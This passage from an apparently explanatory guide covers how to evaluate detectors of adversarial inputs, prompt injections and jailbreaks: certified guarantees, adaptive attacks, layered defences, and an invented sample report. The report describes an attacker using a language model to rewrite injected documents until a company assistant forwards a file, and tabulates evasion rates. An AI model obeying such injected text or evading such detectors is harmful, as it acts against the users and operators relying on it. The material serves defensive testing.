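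The size of the guarantee also varies between inputs, so an average is not enough. With randomised smoothing, Jung and Szyller found a mean certified limit of 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for the mislabelled ones they had planted as weak spots. With calculated ranges, about 4.6% of the planted images had no guarantee. None of their attacks succeeded within a certified limit, but they note earlier work in which rounding errors broke guarantees that were mathematically correct.

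A certificate covers only the kinds of change named in its definition. An image detector certified against slight changes to every pixel may still fail if the attacker rotates the picture. Detectors for essays, prompt injections and jailbreaks are harder to certify, because nobody can list every rewording that keeps a text's meaning. Most of the detectors covered here have no certificate to report, so the entry for this step is "none".

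### Objections to adaptive testing

Adaptive tests take a lot of work, and their results are hard to compare. Each detector needs its own attack, so a lower success rate may only mean that the tester had less time or skill. The static test is still worth reporting because it uses the same attacks on every detector. Adaptive results are easier to compare if testers agree on a limit for effort and publish their attacks so that others can improve on them.

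Guo and colleagues also suggest keeping the detector frozen during the test and holding the attacker to the access and query limits of the original attack. They suggest reporting ordinary attack success separately from success against the detector, along with how much more effort the attacker needs to evade detection. They ran no adaptive attack and state that their results do not establish robustness against one. A team without the resources for an adaptive test can include the same statement.

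A failed attack does not by itself show that a detector is robust, because the attack may have been weak. Testers can check an attack's strength by planting a weakness for it to find, as researchers on adversarial images do. A successful attack needs no such check, because the attacker has produced an input that evades the detector. Adaptive testing is therefore most useful for ruling out bad detectors. Surviving it justifies some confidence in a detector, and more if outsiders ran the test.

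Some critics consider an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited queries unrealistic. A curve of detector performance against the attacker's number of queries allows for this, because the operator of a spam filter can read it at ten queries and a bank can read it at 10,000. It is hard to know which point on the curve applies to one's own attackers, since even unskilled people can use published attack tools.

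If a detector is one of several layers, developers should test the whole system with and without it. ISO/IEC 30107-3 has a measure for this, which VU Security describes as the share of fakes that the whole system accepts as a match. Multiplying the layers' separate error rates instead is risky. Two layers that each catch 90% of attacks let 1% through if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks.

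Guo and colleagues think other layers of defense are necessary however well a detector scores, including strict limits on what an AI system may do and checks on its actions afterwards. Their results support this, since the same activations that revealed attacks with an AUC of 0.993 predicted whether an attack would succeed with an AUC of about 0.51, barely better than chance.

### An example report

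The detector and all the figures below are invented. The detector checks documents for prompt injections before a company's AI assistant reads them.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC | 0.985 |
| F1, half the test documents malicious | 0.91 |
| Traffic and budget | 50,000 documents a day, with staff to review 50 false alarms, so 0.1% |
| Threshold | Set on 20,000 harmless documents from March, then frozen |
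| Realised FPR | 42 of 30,000 harmless documents from April, or 0.14% (95% interval 0.10–0.19%) |
| TPR on published attacks | 1,000 of 1,200, or 83% |
| Worst of six attack families | Injections written as routine office notes: 82 of 200, or 41% (95% interval 34–48%) |
| Precision if one document in 10,000 is malicious | 5.6%, or about 17 false alarms per genuine one |
| Adaptive attacker | Knows the design, sees only verdicts and the assistant's actions, and uses a language model to rewrite failed attempts |
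| Test of blocking repeat senders | Not done |
| Certified guarantee | None |

The adaptive attacker had 100 goals, such as making the assistant forward a file. An attempt counted as a success only if the document passed the detector and the assistant then did what the attacker wanted.

| Attempts allowed per goal | Goals achieved without the detector | Goals achieved with the detector |
|---|---|---|
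| 1 | 30% | 6% |
| 10 | 71% | 24% |
| 100 | 94% | 58% |
| 500 | 97% | 73% |

At the actual false-positive rate, the staff would face about 70 false alarms a day instead of 50. The company can hire more reviewers, or it can raise the threshold, which would lower the detection rates, and repeat the test on new documents. If attempts were independent, a 6% success rate on one try would grow to 46% over ten tries. The measured rate over ten tries is 24%, so every rewrite failed for some goals.

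The detector stops most single attempts, which makes it useful against people who copy a published injection and send it once. The company could reasonably use it if its documents come from known customers and someone would notice a customer sending dozens of strange files. If the assistant also reads pages from the open web, where an attacker can try hundreds of versions unnoticed, the company would need to limit what the assistant can do after reading those pages.
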